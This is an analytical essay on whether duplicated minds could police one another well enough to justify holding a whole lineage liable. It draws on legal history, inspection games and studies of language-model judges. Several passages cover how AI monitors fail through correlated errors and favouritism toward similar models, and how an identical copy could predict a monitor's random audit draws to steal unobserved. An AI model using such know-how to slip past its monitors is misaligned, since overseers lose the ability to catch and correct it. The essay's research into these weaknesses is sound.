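# Whether copies of one mind could monitor each other well enough to justify lineage liability

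## Lineage liability and the monitoring claim behind it

Lineage liability is a hypothetical legal rule for a world in which people can duplicate minds. When one member of a lineage does wrong, the rule holds other members liable. A lineage consists of all the copies descended from one original mind. A copy is a mind made by duplicating the full state of another, including its memories and habits, and it then runs separately. The fork is the moment when one mind becomes two or more separately running copies. The idea is usually set in a world with emulation, where engineers would scan a human brain and simulate it in software, producing a mind as easy to duplicate as any other program. The economist Hanson (2016) describes such a society in detail in *The Age of Em*. He expects lineages, which he calls clans, to become units of liability, finance and politics because copies would trust one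 another more than human relatives or identical twins do.

Suppose an accountant's employer has her brain scanned and starts ten copies, one for each of ten clients. The scan destroys the original brain, as Hanson expects of the first scans, so the ten copies are the whole lineage. All ten remember the same training, marriage and gambling debt. One of them later steals $90,000 from her client and loses it. Under individual liability, the client can sue only the embezzler, who has nothing left. Under lineage liability, the other nine pay $10,000 each, although none of them touched the money or saw that client's books.

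### Why anyone would sanction a group

Rules of this sort are old. In Old English law, as Miceli (2013) recounts in *Collective Responsibility*, the residents of a village where a robbery took place had to raise the alarm and pursue the robber. If they failed to identify him, they had to compensate the victim for his loss. Roman law required the head of a household to pay for wrongs that his sons or slaves committed, or to hand over the offender. Employers today are still liable for many of their employees' torts.

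Historians have read the ancient rules in two ways, as expressions of shared guilt and as deterrents. Lanni (2017), in *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens*, concludes that the Athenians thought of them mainly as deterrents. But only some Athenian collective penalties, chiefly those on boards of magistrates, relied on members to police one another. Most were meant to frighten the potential offender directly.

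The legal scholar Daryl Levinson set out the modern argument from policing in "Collective Sanctions" (2003). In a passage that Chapkovski (2021) quotes in *Strike one hundred to educate one*, Levinson wrote that an authority might punish a group's members, whether or not they are guilty, because they stand "in an advantageous position to identify, monitor, and control" the wrongdoers among them, and the threat of a penalty can move them to do it. An authority outside the group often cannot tell which member did wrong, or can find out only with great effort. The other members can find out more easily, and they may be able to stop the wrongdoer by persuasion, by exclusion or by telling the police. They lack a reason to take the trouble, and a shared penalty gives them one, so the authority in effect delegates its detective work to them.

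Levinson, though, doubts that the people who bear such penalties are always "truly innocent", as Liptak reports in *Is the group responsible for the individual's crime?* Liptak also reports the view of defenders that someone who fails to stop, warn of or report a crime is often little better than the person who commits it. This reply needs the same factual premise as the argument from policing, because a bystander who could not have known of the theft, or could not have prevented it, has not been negligent. If copies turn out to monitor each other poorly, lineage liability therefore loses much of its claim to be fair as well as useful. George Fletcher, a Columbia law professor whom Liptak also quotes, would object even if copies monitored each other well, because he thinks collective guilt, where it exists, does not by itself justify collective punishment.

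Group punishment can be defended without any claim about monitoring. *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (2023), an economic analysis of criminal enforcement, considers a protest of 200 people at which one person does 500 dollars' worth of damage. If fines cost nothing to impose and the enforcer ignores the harm to innocent people, fining everyone 500 dollars deters as well as fining fifty randomly chosen people 2,000 dollars each, or one person 100,000 dollars, and the enforcer should spend nothing on finding the culprit. The article presents this as a warning and an explanation of how some policing works, not as a recommendation. Applied to the accountants, the same reasoning would mean fining each of the ten copies 90,000 dollars, for a total of ten times the client's loss, whether or not the copies knew anything about one another.

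Another defence also does not depend on monitoring. Chapkovski describes an argument from preferences, in which a potential wrongdoer holds back because she cares about the others who would be held liable. Copies might care about each other a good deal. But if affection is what deters them, the Levinson argument plays no part in the deterrence. The claim about monitoring is the one that needs testing, because only it explains why these particular innocents should be held liable, namely that they could have done something about the wrongdoing.

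### Neighbours and copies

In the standard human examples, members of a group know about each other because they live or work near each other. The jurist Richard Posner, as summarised in *Of Sinners & Scapegoats*, traced collective liability in early societies partly to the lack of privacy in settlements without separate rooms or doors, where everybody knew everybody's business. The Grameen Bank lends to small groups of villagers who choose their partners and guarantee one another's loans, and it relies on what they already know about each other. An employer can watch its employees at work.

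The ten accountants have none of this. They work for different clients, and after the fork no copy sees what another sees unless somebody arranges it. Their situation looks more like a scattered company's. In *Corporate Crime and Deterrence*, Hamdani and Klement (2008) argue that severe penalties on the whole firm are likely to fail in decentralised organisations where individual wrongdoers are hard to identify, which is where firm liability is most needed for deterrence.

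Copies have shared dispositions in place of proximity. These are tendencies to think and act that they have in common because they had the same state at the fork. The copy at client number four has never seen the ledgers at client number seven, but she remembers the debt, and she may know what she would do with weak controls and a bad month. Whether that sort of knowledge can replace a neighbour's is an open question, and Levinson's argument does not settle it because it concerns groups of ordinary people.

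### A yardstick for copies and outsiders

The insider monitoring advantage is the degree to which copies prevent or expose each other's wrongs better than outsiders would. An outsider is any monitor that is not a copy in the lineage, such as a regulator, an auditor or the company whose computers run the copies. Copies may know a great deal about each other and still add nothing, for example if the client's auditor would have caught a copy's theft from the client anyway.

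A simple product helps to keep the parts of the claim separate. The share of wrongs that copies stop is

k × w × s

where k is the chance that a copy foresees or notices the wrong, w is the chance that a copy who has noticed it chooses to act, and s is the chance that the action works. A wrong counts as stopped if someone prevents it or exposes it in time to undo the harm. Since w applies only to wrongs that a copy has noticed, and s only to those on which a copy has acted, the multiplication is exact and does not assume that the three chances are unrelated. For the moment each figure describes the rest of the lineage taken together, which leaves aside how many copies ought to be liable.

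Suppose, with invented numbers, that copies foresee or notice 60% of each other's wrongs, act on half of those, and succeed in 80% of the cases where they act. They would stop 24% of the wrongs. An outsider who notices only 30% but always acts, with the same success rate, would also stop 24%.

| Who monitors | k | w | s | Share of wrongs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies alone | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 24% |
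| Outsider alone | 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 | 24% |
| Both, with independent catches | | | | about 42% |
| Both, catching the same cases | | | | 24% |

The copies know twice as much as the outsider but are half as willing to act, so the two differences cancel out. More generally, when s is the same for both and the outsider always acts, copies do better only if their w exceeds the outsider's k divided by their own k. A lineage that knows three times as much as its regulator therefore does better as long as it acts on more than a third of the wrongs it knows about.

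A real case shows how far k and w can come apart. *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* opens with a rape in Michigan in 1999, for which DNA evidence pointed to a pair of identical twins and could not distinguish between them. If he accepted the DNA result, the innocent brother could identify the offender by elimination, so his k was close to 1. Both men denied any involvement, and both were still free when the article appeared. (Elimination would help the accountants much less. An innocent copy among ten can rule out only herself.)

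The last two rows of the table show the effect of adding copies to the existing outside auditors, which is the realistic case, since nobody would dismiss the auditors. If each group catches 24% of thefts and their catches are independent, about 58% of thefts (0.76 × 0.76) get past both, and together they catch about 42%. If both catch the same thefts, the total stays at 24% and the copies add nothing. In the best case, the copies catch only thefts the auditors miss, and the total rises to 48%. High accuracy among copies is therefore weak evidence for lineage liability until we know which cases they get right.

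Liability mainly affects w. It may also raise k a little by leading copies to look harder, but a fine can't give a copy knowledge she has no means of getting. If copies would restrain each other without the rule, preventing those wrongs is not a benefit of the rule.

The gain must be weighed against the added burden of monitoring and the harm that sanctions do to innocent copies. *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* criticizes most earlier writing on collective liability for ignoring the harm to the innocent. It also cites work suggesting that such liability can weaken people's incentive to take care and encourage those who know the culprit to lie, so it is unclear whether collective liability leads to reporting or concealment.

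In the independent case, the accountant copies raise the share of thefts stopped by about 18 percentage points, which saves about 16,400 dollars per attempted theft of 90,000 dollars. But 58% of attempts still succeed, and if the embezzler can never pay, the innocent copies lose about 52,000 dollars per attempt on average. Much of that loss is a transfer to the client. Even so, if more than about 32 cents of every dollar taken from an innocent copy counts as a real loss, because of hardship or unfairness, the rule costs more than it saves, even with free monitoring. This calculation leaves out any thefts the rule deters, which would count in its favour.

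### What evidence exists

Few studies have directly tested collective sanctions, even among ordinary people. Chapkovski ran one with students at Columbia University, in groups of three over fifteen rounds. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. Each token in the pool returned half a token to every member of the group. A computer checked one group in three. Under individual sanctions, a student who had put in 10 tokens or fewer lost 7 tokens. Under collective sanctions, all three students lost 7 tokens if any of them had done so. In half of the treatments, students could also pay to fine one another.

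Without peer fines, students' average contributions did not differ significantly between collective and individual sanctions. With peer fines, students contributed significantly less under collective sanctions, and 36% of contributions fell below the threshold, compared with 31% under individual sanctions. Levinson's argument implies that collective sanctions should help most when peer fines are available.

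This counts against the idea that shared penalties reliably produce useful policing, but it has little bearing on the claim about knowledge. The computer detected shortfalls at no cost, so the students had no informational advantage to offer, as Chapkovski acknowledges. The expected fine was also small, at about 2.3 tokens, while contributing 11 tokens cost a student 5.5. A different experiment, *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation*, found more cooperation under collective punishment than under individual punishment or no punishment when members had helped set up the sanction and committed themselves to it. A mind about to fork could make such a commitment once, on behalf of all its copies, though they might not still feel bound by it a year later.

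The evidence about copies themselves is indirect. Nobody has yet emulated a human mind, so nobody has watched one copy try to predict or restrain another.

Research on human self-knowledge is relevant to k. If people predict their own conduct badly, a copy who asks "what would I do?" is using an unreliable method to predict another copy. A person who predicts her own conduct also has some control over it, and can keep a resolution because she announced it, but a copy has no such control over another copy.

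Identical twins are the nearest thing to copies in ordinary social life, and they can show how people treat someone very like themselves when loyalty and the law conflict. But twins have never shared a brain state or a memory of being the same person, so they probably understate how alike copies would be, at least soon after a fork. Animals that reproduce by cloning, such as some fish and crayfish, allow tighter control, because researchers can raise genetically identical individuals in nearly identical conditions and measure how far their behaviour still diverges. These studies can show how differences develop from small beginnings, but the animals also start without shared memories, and studying them can't show whether a copy would report another copy's crime.

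Instances of language models are the only exact copies of a complex behaving system that people can question in large numbers. An instance is one running process of an AI model. It shares its weights (the numbers set in training) with other instances but has its own context, the text it has before it. Experimenters can give one instance a chance to cheat, ask another what the first will do, and ask a different model, as the outsider, the same question. Because they can repeat this thousands of times, instances are the best available test of k and of overlap between insiders and outsiders. They are a much weaker guide to w. An instance owns nothing that a court could take, and its readiness to report another instance may reflect its developer's training more than loyalty or fear of a fine. Results from a system trained on text also do not carry over directly to an emulated human, such as an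 accountant with a marriage and a debt.

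## What shared dispositions let one copy predict about another

The obvious way for one copy to forecast another is projection. The accountant at client number four imagines herself in the situation of the copy at client number seven and predicts that the copy will do what she would do.

Suppose one copy hears that the bookkeeper at copy seven's office left in March and that nobody has reconciled the bank account since. She pictures herself in that office, with the gambling debt they both remember, and decides that she might move money out of the account if she had just lost badly and believed she could put it back by the end of the month. She then attributes the same tendency to copy seven, and perhaps telephones her or the client. An auditor with a different sort of mind would work from lists of warning signs and records of past frauds, which are thin for a first offence in an unusual setting.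 Projection should have its biggest advantage in such cases, because it needs no history of anyone's behaviour.

To predict what another copy will do, a copy needs similar dispositions, knowledge of the other's situation and an accurate idea of what she herself would do in it. Copy seven may have joined a support group and stopped gambling. Copy four may not have heard that the bookkeeper left, or may sincerely but wrongly believe that she would never steal. That last mistake is a problem for a lineage because the other innocent copies would probably make it too.

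Even when projection works, it identifies dangerous situations rather than dangerous copies. If all ten accountants have the same dispositions, they would all do the same thing with an unreconciled account, and they differ only in which of them has one. Levinson's argument treats group members as able to identify the wrongdoer. Shared dispositions help with that only when combined with facts about which copy was in which situation, and an outsider may have more of those facts than the copies do.

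Rare wrongs are also hard to forecast usefully. If an accountant like this one steals in 2% of working years, a copy who always predicts honesty will be right 98% of the time but prevent no thefts. Since k counts only the wrongs that a copy foresees or notices, it can stay close to zero even when copies predict each other's everyday behaviour very well.

### Similarity without a bonus for identity

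An experiment by Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, comes close to testing projection. They used 21 open models from four families, the largest more than 200 times the size of the smallest. A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, which is in effect a disposition to produce it. They took pairs of sentences that differed in one feature, one grammatical and one not, and recorded how much more probable each model made one than the other. Separately, they asked each model which sentence was better English, or whether a given sentence was acceptable, in eight different wordings. They then measured how closely model A's answers tracked model B's probabilities for every A and B, including when A and B were the same model.

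The closest pairs, after a model paired with itself, were models that differed only in their random seed, the arbitrary numbers from which training starts. Next came a base model and its instruction-trained version, then other members of one family, then unrelated models. Song and colleagues excluded the sentences on which nearly all the models agreed, since those leave little room for a model to predict itself better than other models can. This left 294 pairs of sentences.

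The more similar two models were, as measured by how closely their probabilities agreed, the better one model's answers tracked the other's probabilities (a correlation of 0.32). Being the same model added nothing to this, and a model's answers fitted the probabilities of its seed variants about as well as they fitted its own. Only unrelated models did significantly worse than the model itself, by 0.03 on the correlation scale, and after controlling for similarity they did slightly better than expected.

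A second experiment replaced grammar with word prediction. Each model chose between two continuations of a text, in four sets of 1,000 items drawn from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. Neither continuation is correct in the nonsense and the random strings, so two models could not agree there merely by both being right. Again, the more similar two models were, the better one's answers tracked the other's probabilities, and being the same model gave no extra benefit.

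If similarity is all that matters, then soon after the fork, copy four's projected answer for copy seven should be about as good as the one copy seven would give about herself, although it will get worse as their lives diverge. But the seed variants had never shared a trained state. They came out alike because they went through the same training from different starting points. The prediction therefore doesn't depend on descent from a common original, and any sufficiently similar mind could make it. A regulator who could employ one more copy of the accountant as a paid inspector would get the same forecasts without making anybody liable.

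The correlations in the grammar experiment were weak, though. Even those between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation from item to item. The models mostly got the grammar right when asked, so they had understood the question, but their answers seem to have drawn on something other than what governed their choice of words. A copy who asks "what would I do?" may be inaccurate for the same reason. How inaccurate depends on whether minds have privileged access to their own tendencies.

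Nobody in these experiments asked one model to predict another, and choosing between verb forms is very different from embezzling money. Song and colleagues also allow that larger, closed models might show the self-knowledge that theirs lacked. Still, the result shifts the burden of proof to anyone who thinks that copies have a special insight into each other, beyond what similarity alone would give.

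### When the monitor feels the same temptation

Shared dispositions are most useful for predicting the wrongs that a monitoring copy is least fit to oppose. If copy seven steals because of something all the copies share, such as the debt they remember, copy four is well placed to foresee the theft. But she feels the same pull, so she may be stealing from her own client, or may find copy seven's excuse persuasive because it is the one she would use. If the cause is peculiar to copy seven, such as a new lover who needs money, copy four can oppose the theft with a clear conscience, but she is unlikely to foresee it because she can't infer it from her own reactions.

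The effect on the proportion of wrongs stopped can be large. In this invented example, 70% of thefts have a cause the copies share.

| Cause of the theft | Share of thefts | k | w | s | Stopped, as a share of all thefts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by the copies | 70% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 17.9% |
| Peculiar to one copy | 30% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.8% |
| All thefts | 100% | | | | 21.8% |

Across all thefts, the copies foresee 62% and would be willing to act against 52%. Multiplying those averages by the same 80% success rate gives 26%, which is too high because the copies are more likely to foresee the thefts they are reluctant to act against.

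A mind may know its weaknesses and plan around them while they aren't affecting it. The accountant's tendency to steal depends on a bad month and weak controls, and at any given time most of the copies have neither. Before the fork, or in any calm week after it, she can ask every client to require two signatures on transfers and arrange for each copy to show her bank balance to another. An outsider could impose precautions too, but would have to guess which ones fit her.

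That reply works well for a weakness with a painful history, such as the gambling debt, but much less well for a fault the mind has never noticed. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a case among AI judges, which are models that grade other models' work. A powerful judge praised a faulty solution to a problem about intervals. When it tried to solve the problem itself, it succeeded once in three attempts, and its answers contained variants of the same misconception. A smaller, cheaper judge solved the problem in all three attempts and was not misled by the faulty solution.

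Testing the powerful judge cost about 15 pence, so finding out in advance which faults a monitor shares can be cheap. But the experimenters graded the judge's attempts using checks it had never seen. A lineage may likewise need an outsider to find its blind spots before it can plan around them.

### Mistakes that copies make together

Suppose all ten accountants learned on the same course that a certain kind of ledger entry is harmless, and copy seven hides her theft behind entries of that kind. None of the others would examine those entries closely. This is correlated error, the tendency of similar minds to make the same mistake on the same case, and it can happen even when every monitor is honest and diligent.

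A simple model gives an idea of the cost. Let e be the share of wrongs that one monitor misses, n the number of monitors, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) the correlation between their misses. In a fraction ρ of cases the monitors all succeed or fail together, and they fail with probability e. In the remaining cases they judge independently, and all n of them fail with probability eⁿ. The share of wrongs that every monitor misses is therefore

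miss rate = ρe + (1 − ρ)eⁿ

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) derives a more general form of this expression for groups of AI agents. With e = 0.3, n = 5 and ρ = 0.6, the first term is 0.18 and the second is 0.4 × 0.00243, or about 0.001. Five such monitors would all miss about 18% of cases, while five independent ones would all miss 0.24%. Adding monitors hardly helps, because the second term is already close to zero and the first does not depend on n.

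A correlation of 0.6 is plausible, since even different models often come near it. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.69 among the errors of three models judging how prediction-market questions had turned out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found a lower average, 0.39, for nine models from seven families judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges.

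Engineers who design redundant equipment use the term "beta factor" for the share of failures that comes from a common cause. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calculates a beta factor of about 0.46 for a panel like Kohli's, assuming each judge misses one fault in ten. The engineering standard it cites gives an expected range of 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics of diverse design.

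Those figures are for models that are not copies. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) compared pairs of copies with pairs of different models on the same task. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate roughly. Across questions, the errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, against 0.59 for answers from different models. Thirty answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent answers. Three rounds of discussion among copies removed 93% of their disagreement but left their shared error unchanged, so agreement among members of a lineage who have conferred would be poor evidence that they are right.

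Fortuna and Bertalanič's 0.91 does not strictly belong in the formula, because they measured the size of errors rather than hits and misses. As a rough guide, though, if one copy misses 30% of wrongs, adding a second copy whose misses correlate with the first's at ρ = 0.9 lowers the joint miss rate to 27.9%. Adding an equally good outsider with ρ = 0.6 lowers it to 21.6%. Even an outsider who misses half of all wrongs would lower it to about 24% if ρ = 0.4.

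*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on a task closer to monitoring. Models had to interpret a teammate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Copies of one model failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Four different Claude models, all reading the same transcript, were individually less accurate than copies of Claude Opus. But when the teammate had received a hint, the four models jointly misread that teammate in 7.5% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the copies.

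Two larger surveys show how far this resemblance extends beyond copies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that had both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on 14,042 questions the figure was 60%, where a random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on 12,032 questions it was 42%, against about 13% by chance. These percentages are not values of ρ, since they leave out how often both models err. In a third dataset, 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job description and tended to depart from human ratings in the same direction. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more in their mistakes on the question sets. More accurate models also had more mistakes in common, even when they were unrelated.

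*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. It takes the observed agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy, and divides the result by the largest excess possible. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance. Nine judge models marked answers by 39 others without an answer key, and they gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. With accuracy held constant, it was between 0.35 and 0.65 and still significant for every judge. One Qwen judge passed 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

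Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that their mistakes became more alike as capability rose, even between models from different developers. If that continues, an AI auditor from a rival company will offer less and less protection against a lineage's blind spots. Human auditors may keep more of their value. Kohli calculated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human annotators, depending on the dataset, and 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

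A lineage's monitors resemble the offender as well as each other, which creates a further difficulty. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each model saw answers from all six, in a fresh context and with the authorship hidden. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. The experimenters then hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, and in 79% of cases it made the same error or a compatible one. A copy who uses projection, asking what she would have done, is also solving the problem again, so she will often predict the mistake correctly without recognising it as a mistake.

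A second copy is still a better check than the wrongdoer's own conscience. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that most models catch errors presented as someone else's that they miss in their own output. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judge an action more leniently when it appears in their own earlier turn in a conversation, but that being told the same model had acted did not by itself make them lenient. A copy who reviews work she did not do therefore avoids the bias people have toward their own work, though she still shares any mistaken belief that led to it.

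The formula may also overstate the joint miss rate, because it assumes that in every shared case either all the monitors miss or none do. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, lets the chance of a miss vary smoothly from case to case. With the same inputs of e = 0.3, ρ = 0.6 and five monitors, Han's model gives a joint miss rate of about 14% instead of 18%. Adding monitors still helps, but slowly, because most cases that fool four monitors will also fool a fifth. If no copy ever recognises certain wrongs, the miss rate again has a floor. Han recommends changing the kind of model or the source of evidence rather than adding more checks. The accountants can vary their evidence without outside help, by having one copy read the bank statements while another telephones the suppliers, but this will not correct a false belief that both copies share.

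Outsiders do not reliably make different mistakes either. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), two large models from different families had an error consistency of 0.78, where 1 is complete consistency, compared with 0.52 for two models of different sizes from the same family. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), by contrast, three leading models that checked the work of AI agents shared only 16% of their errors on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. The overlap between copies and outsiders evidently depends on the task, so a legislator would have to measure it for the wrongs the rule is meant to catch.

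How an authority combines its monitors' reports also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on questions about that country's law. The majority answer was right 84% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98% of the questions. One well-founded alarm is enough to catch a thief, even if most monitors miss the theft, as long as someone can check the false alarms. A varied group is likely to include a member who raises that alarm, while nine copies of the same accountant are much less likely to.

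### When the watched copy predicts the watcher

Copy seven can also ask "what would I do?" If copy four plans to check the books at the end of the quarter, when theft is most tempting, copy seven can work that out and steal mid-quarter instead. Copy four can foresee this and move her check, but copy seven can foresee that too. The reasoning has no natural stopping point, because neither copy can think further ahead than the other.

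Game theorists call this an inspection game. As *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains, no fixed pair of choices is stable, because one side would always want to switch, and so in equilibrium both sides act at random with certain probabilities. Let a be the probability of an audit. An offender gains g if nobody audits and pays a penalty P if somebody does, so on average she expects to make

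(1 − a)g − aP

from stealing, and nothing from staying honest. She is indifferent when a = g/(g + P). With g = 10 and P = 90, in thousands of dollars, this is 10/100, or 10%. If copy four audits in 11% of periods, copy seven expects to lose $1,000 on each attempt, and theft no longer pays.

In this version, a thief who is caught gives back the money and pays P on top. In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025), the offender keeps the gain g and pays a single penalty p, so the critical audit rate is g/p. The two versions agree when p = g + P.

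In equilibrium, the rate of theft depends on the inspector's stakes, not the thief's. If an audit costs c and catching a thief is worth r to the inspector, she is indifferent about auditing when the probability of theft is c/r. A heavier penalty for the thief therefore reduces the auditing needed but leaves the amount of theft unchanged, which is the paradox in Ishikawa and Fontanari's title. This helps the case for lineage liability, because liability raises r. Suppose an audit costs copy four $500. If exposing the theft in time saves her the $10,000 she would otherwise owe, the equilibrium rate of theft is 5%. If she stood to gain only a $1,000 bonus, it would be 50%.

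However, the paradox may not hold outside the simple model. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated finite populations in which citizens and inspectors imitate whoever is doing better, and found that high penalties could eliminate crime.

An inspector does even better if she can commit to her random strategy in advance. *Inspection games* of this sort go back to a model by Dresher in which an inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that such a commitment leads the other side to act legally as long as inspections remain. The accountant could adopt a binding audit schedule before the fork, with a fixed rate and random dates.

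All of this assumes that copy seven cannot guess the audit dates, but an identical copy might be able to. Suppose copy four thinks of a number between 0 and 1 each morning and audits if it is below 0.1. Copy seven, in the same state and asking herself the same question, may think of the same number. If the copies are emulations, the match can be exact, because two programs that run the same pseudorandom generator from the same starting value produce the same sequence. Copy seven can then steal only on mornings when the number is above 0.1, so copy four never catches her, even though she still audits 10% of the time.

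She therefore needs a source of randomness that copy seven neither shares nor can see, such as dice thrown after the fork or electrical noise in her own hardware. She can publish the audit rate as long as she keeps the draw secret. Partial secrecy is not enough, because if copy seven can guess well enough to pick days on which the chance of an audit is 5% instead of 10%, copy seven expects to make $5,000 from each theft. An outside auditor whose habits of mind are unfamiliar to copy seven has some of this protection without taking any precautions.

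Choosing checks by dice removes the watched copy's advantage, but also much of the watcher's, because she no longer checks when she expects a theft. She still knows what a mind like hers could try. If the accountant knows eight ways to hide a missing payment and the client's auditor knows only five of them, a careful thief will use one of the other three. Copy four can list all eight and roll dice to pick which to check for. Projection also still helps against unplanned thefts, since a copy who takes money in a panic has probably not considered when the watcher will look.

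## Whether a mind's knowledge of itself is good enough

A copy who projects onto another copy starts from her picture of herself. How often she foresees a wrong, which is part of k, therefore depends on how well she knows herself. Psychologists have measured self-knowledge in people, and AI researchers have measured it in language models, where they can control what evidence each party has.

### What people get wrong about themselves

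In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) asked Cornell University students whether they would buy a daffodil in an upcoming charity drive. The students expected 56% of their peers, on average, to buy at least one, and 83% expected to do so themselves, but only 43% did. In another experiment, students predicted that they would give $2.44 of a $5 participation fee to charity and that a peer would give $1.83. Actual donations averaged $1.53.

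People commonly rate themselves as kinder than their peers. The students did so because they judged themselves much too generously, while judging their peers fairly accurately. Two further experiments suggested that this happens partly because people use information about how most others behave when they predict somebody else's behavior, but disregard it when they predict their own.

This is a problem for projection. Suppose the wrong were failing to buy a flower, which 57% of the students did. Their predictions implied a rate of 17% for themselves and 44% for their peers. If copy four thinks of copy seven as herself, she will judge her too favorably. She would probably predict better by thinking of copy seven as just another accountant with access to a loosely guarded account, but an auditor can do that too.

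A forecast can be wrong on average and still be useful, though. Suppose three copies work in offices where the true chance of theft in a year is 2%, 10% and 30%. One forecaster puts the chances at 1%, 5% and 15%, and another puts all three at 14%. The first forecaster's figures are all half what they should be, but they rank the offices correctly, and anyone who learns of her bias can double them. The second has the average right but can't tell which office to check first. A monitor with limited time mostly needs to tell riskier situations from safer ones, and a test of average accuracy can miss that ability.

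In a later paper, *The Mixed Blessings of Self-Knowledge in Behavioral Prediction* (2006), Epley and Dunning found that people's predictions about themselves were more biased than their predictions about peers, but better at identifying who would behave generously. So people seem to know something about themselves beyond what people in general are like. But this knowledge helps distinguish one person from another, which is of little use among copies who have just forked. The daffodil results provide little evidence about whether it also helps distinguish one situation from another.

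Self-knowledge also varies with the trait. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, had 165 people each rated by themselves, four friends and up to four strangers, and compared the ratings with how the people behaved in a battery of tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and similar traits, which are hard to see from outside. Their friends were better judges of intelligence and creativity, where people strongly want to think well of themselves. All three groups judged talkativeness and other visible traits about equally well.

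Vazire did not test honesty with money. Because that trait is both hard to see and flattering to claim, the account gives no firm prediction for it. It does suggest that copy four may be good at judging how copy seven feels after a heavy loss at cards, but much worse at judging whether copy seven will take the client's money because of it.

### A test with equal evidence

In studies of people, a person and her friend have different evidence about her. She may predict her own behaviour well only because she was present for everything she did, and a friend who had followed her around might do equally well. Privileged access is information that a mind has about itself and that an observer with the same behavioural record lacks. The difference matters for lineage liability because an outsider can, in principle, obtain the behavioural record.

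*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to test whether a language model predicts its own behaviour better than another model with the same record of that behaviour. The researchers collected a model's responses to many prompts, then trained it to predict properties of its own responses to new prompts, such as the second word it would write. They trained another model on the same data to predict the first one. If only the record matters, the two should do about equally well. In one comparison, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on Llama's behaviour, was correct 31.8% of the time. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but did not extend to more complex ones.

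Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether this advantage exists. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked four models to each write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, was high or low. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always answered "high", and when it asked for a factual one they nearly always answered "low", whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from the same prompt and sentence, and none of these judgements was more accurate than chance.

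That paper also proposes a stricter definition of introspection, which fits the question about copies well. Introspection must be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. If an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes, she can report her fever correctly, but so could anyone else who looked at it. The condition about computation leaves room for a modest advantage, since a copy might merely need less computation than an outsider to find out the same thing.

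Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a small but consistent advantage. They gave 18 models cases to judge, such as whether a patient with a certain profile has heart disease, and asked for a decision and an explanation. Other models then predicted the decision on a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

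gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

To test for privileged access, each explanation was replaced with one written by a model from a different family that had reached the same decision. In all five families tested, the gain was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points larger with the models' own explanations than with the substitutes. In the GPT-5 family, for instance, it was 35.9% compared with 31.7%.

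An outsider's explanation thus achieved most of what the model's own did. If the predicting models start out wrong on 30% of cases, 4.3 points of gain mean about 1.3 more correct predictions per hundred. The substitute explanations all came from other model families, so a close relative might have matched the model itself, as happened with the grammar judgements. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6%, compared with 43% on diabetes cases. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight into four men, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the men and women swapped places. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led every predicting model to the wrong answer.

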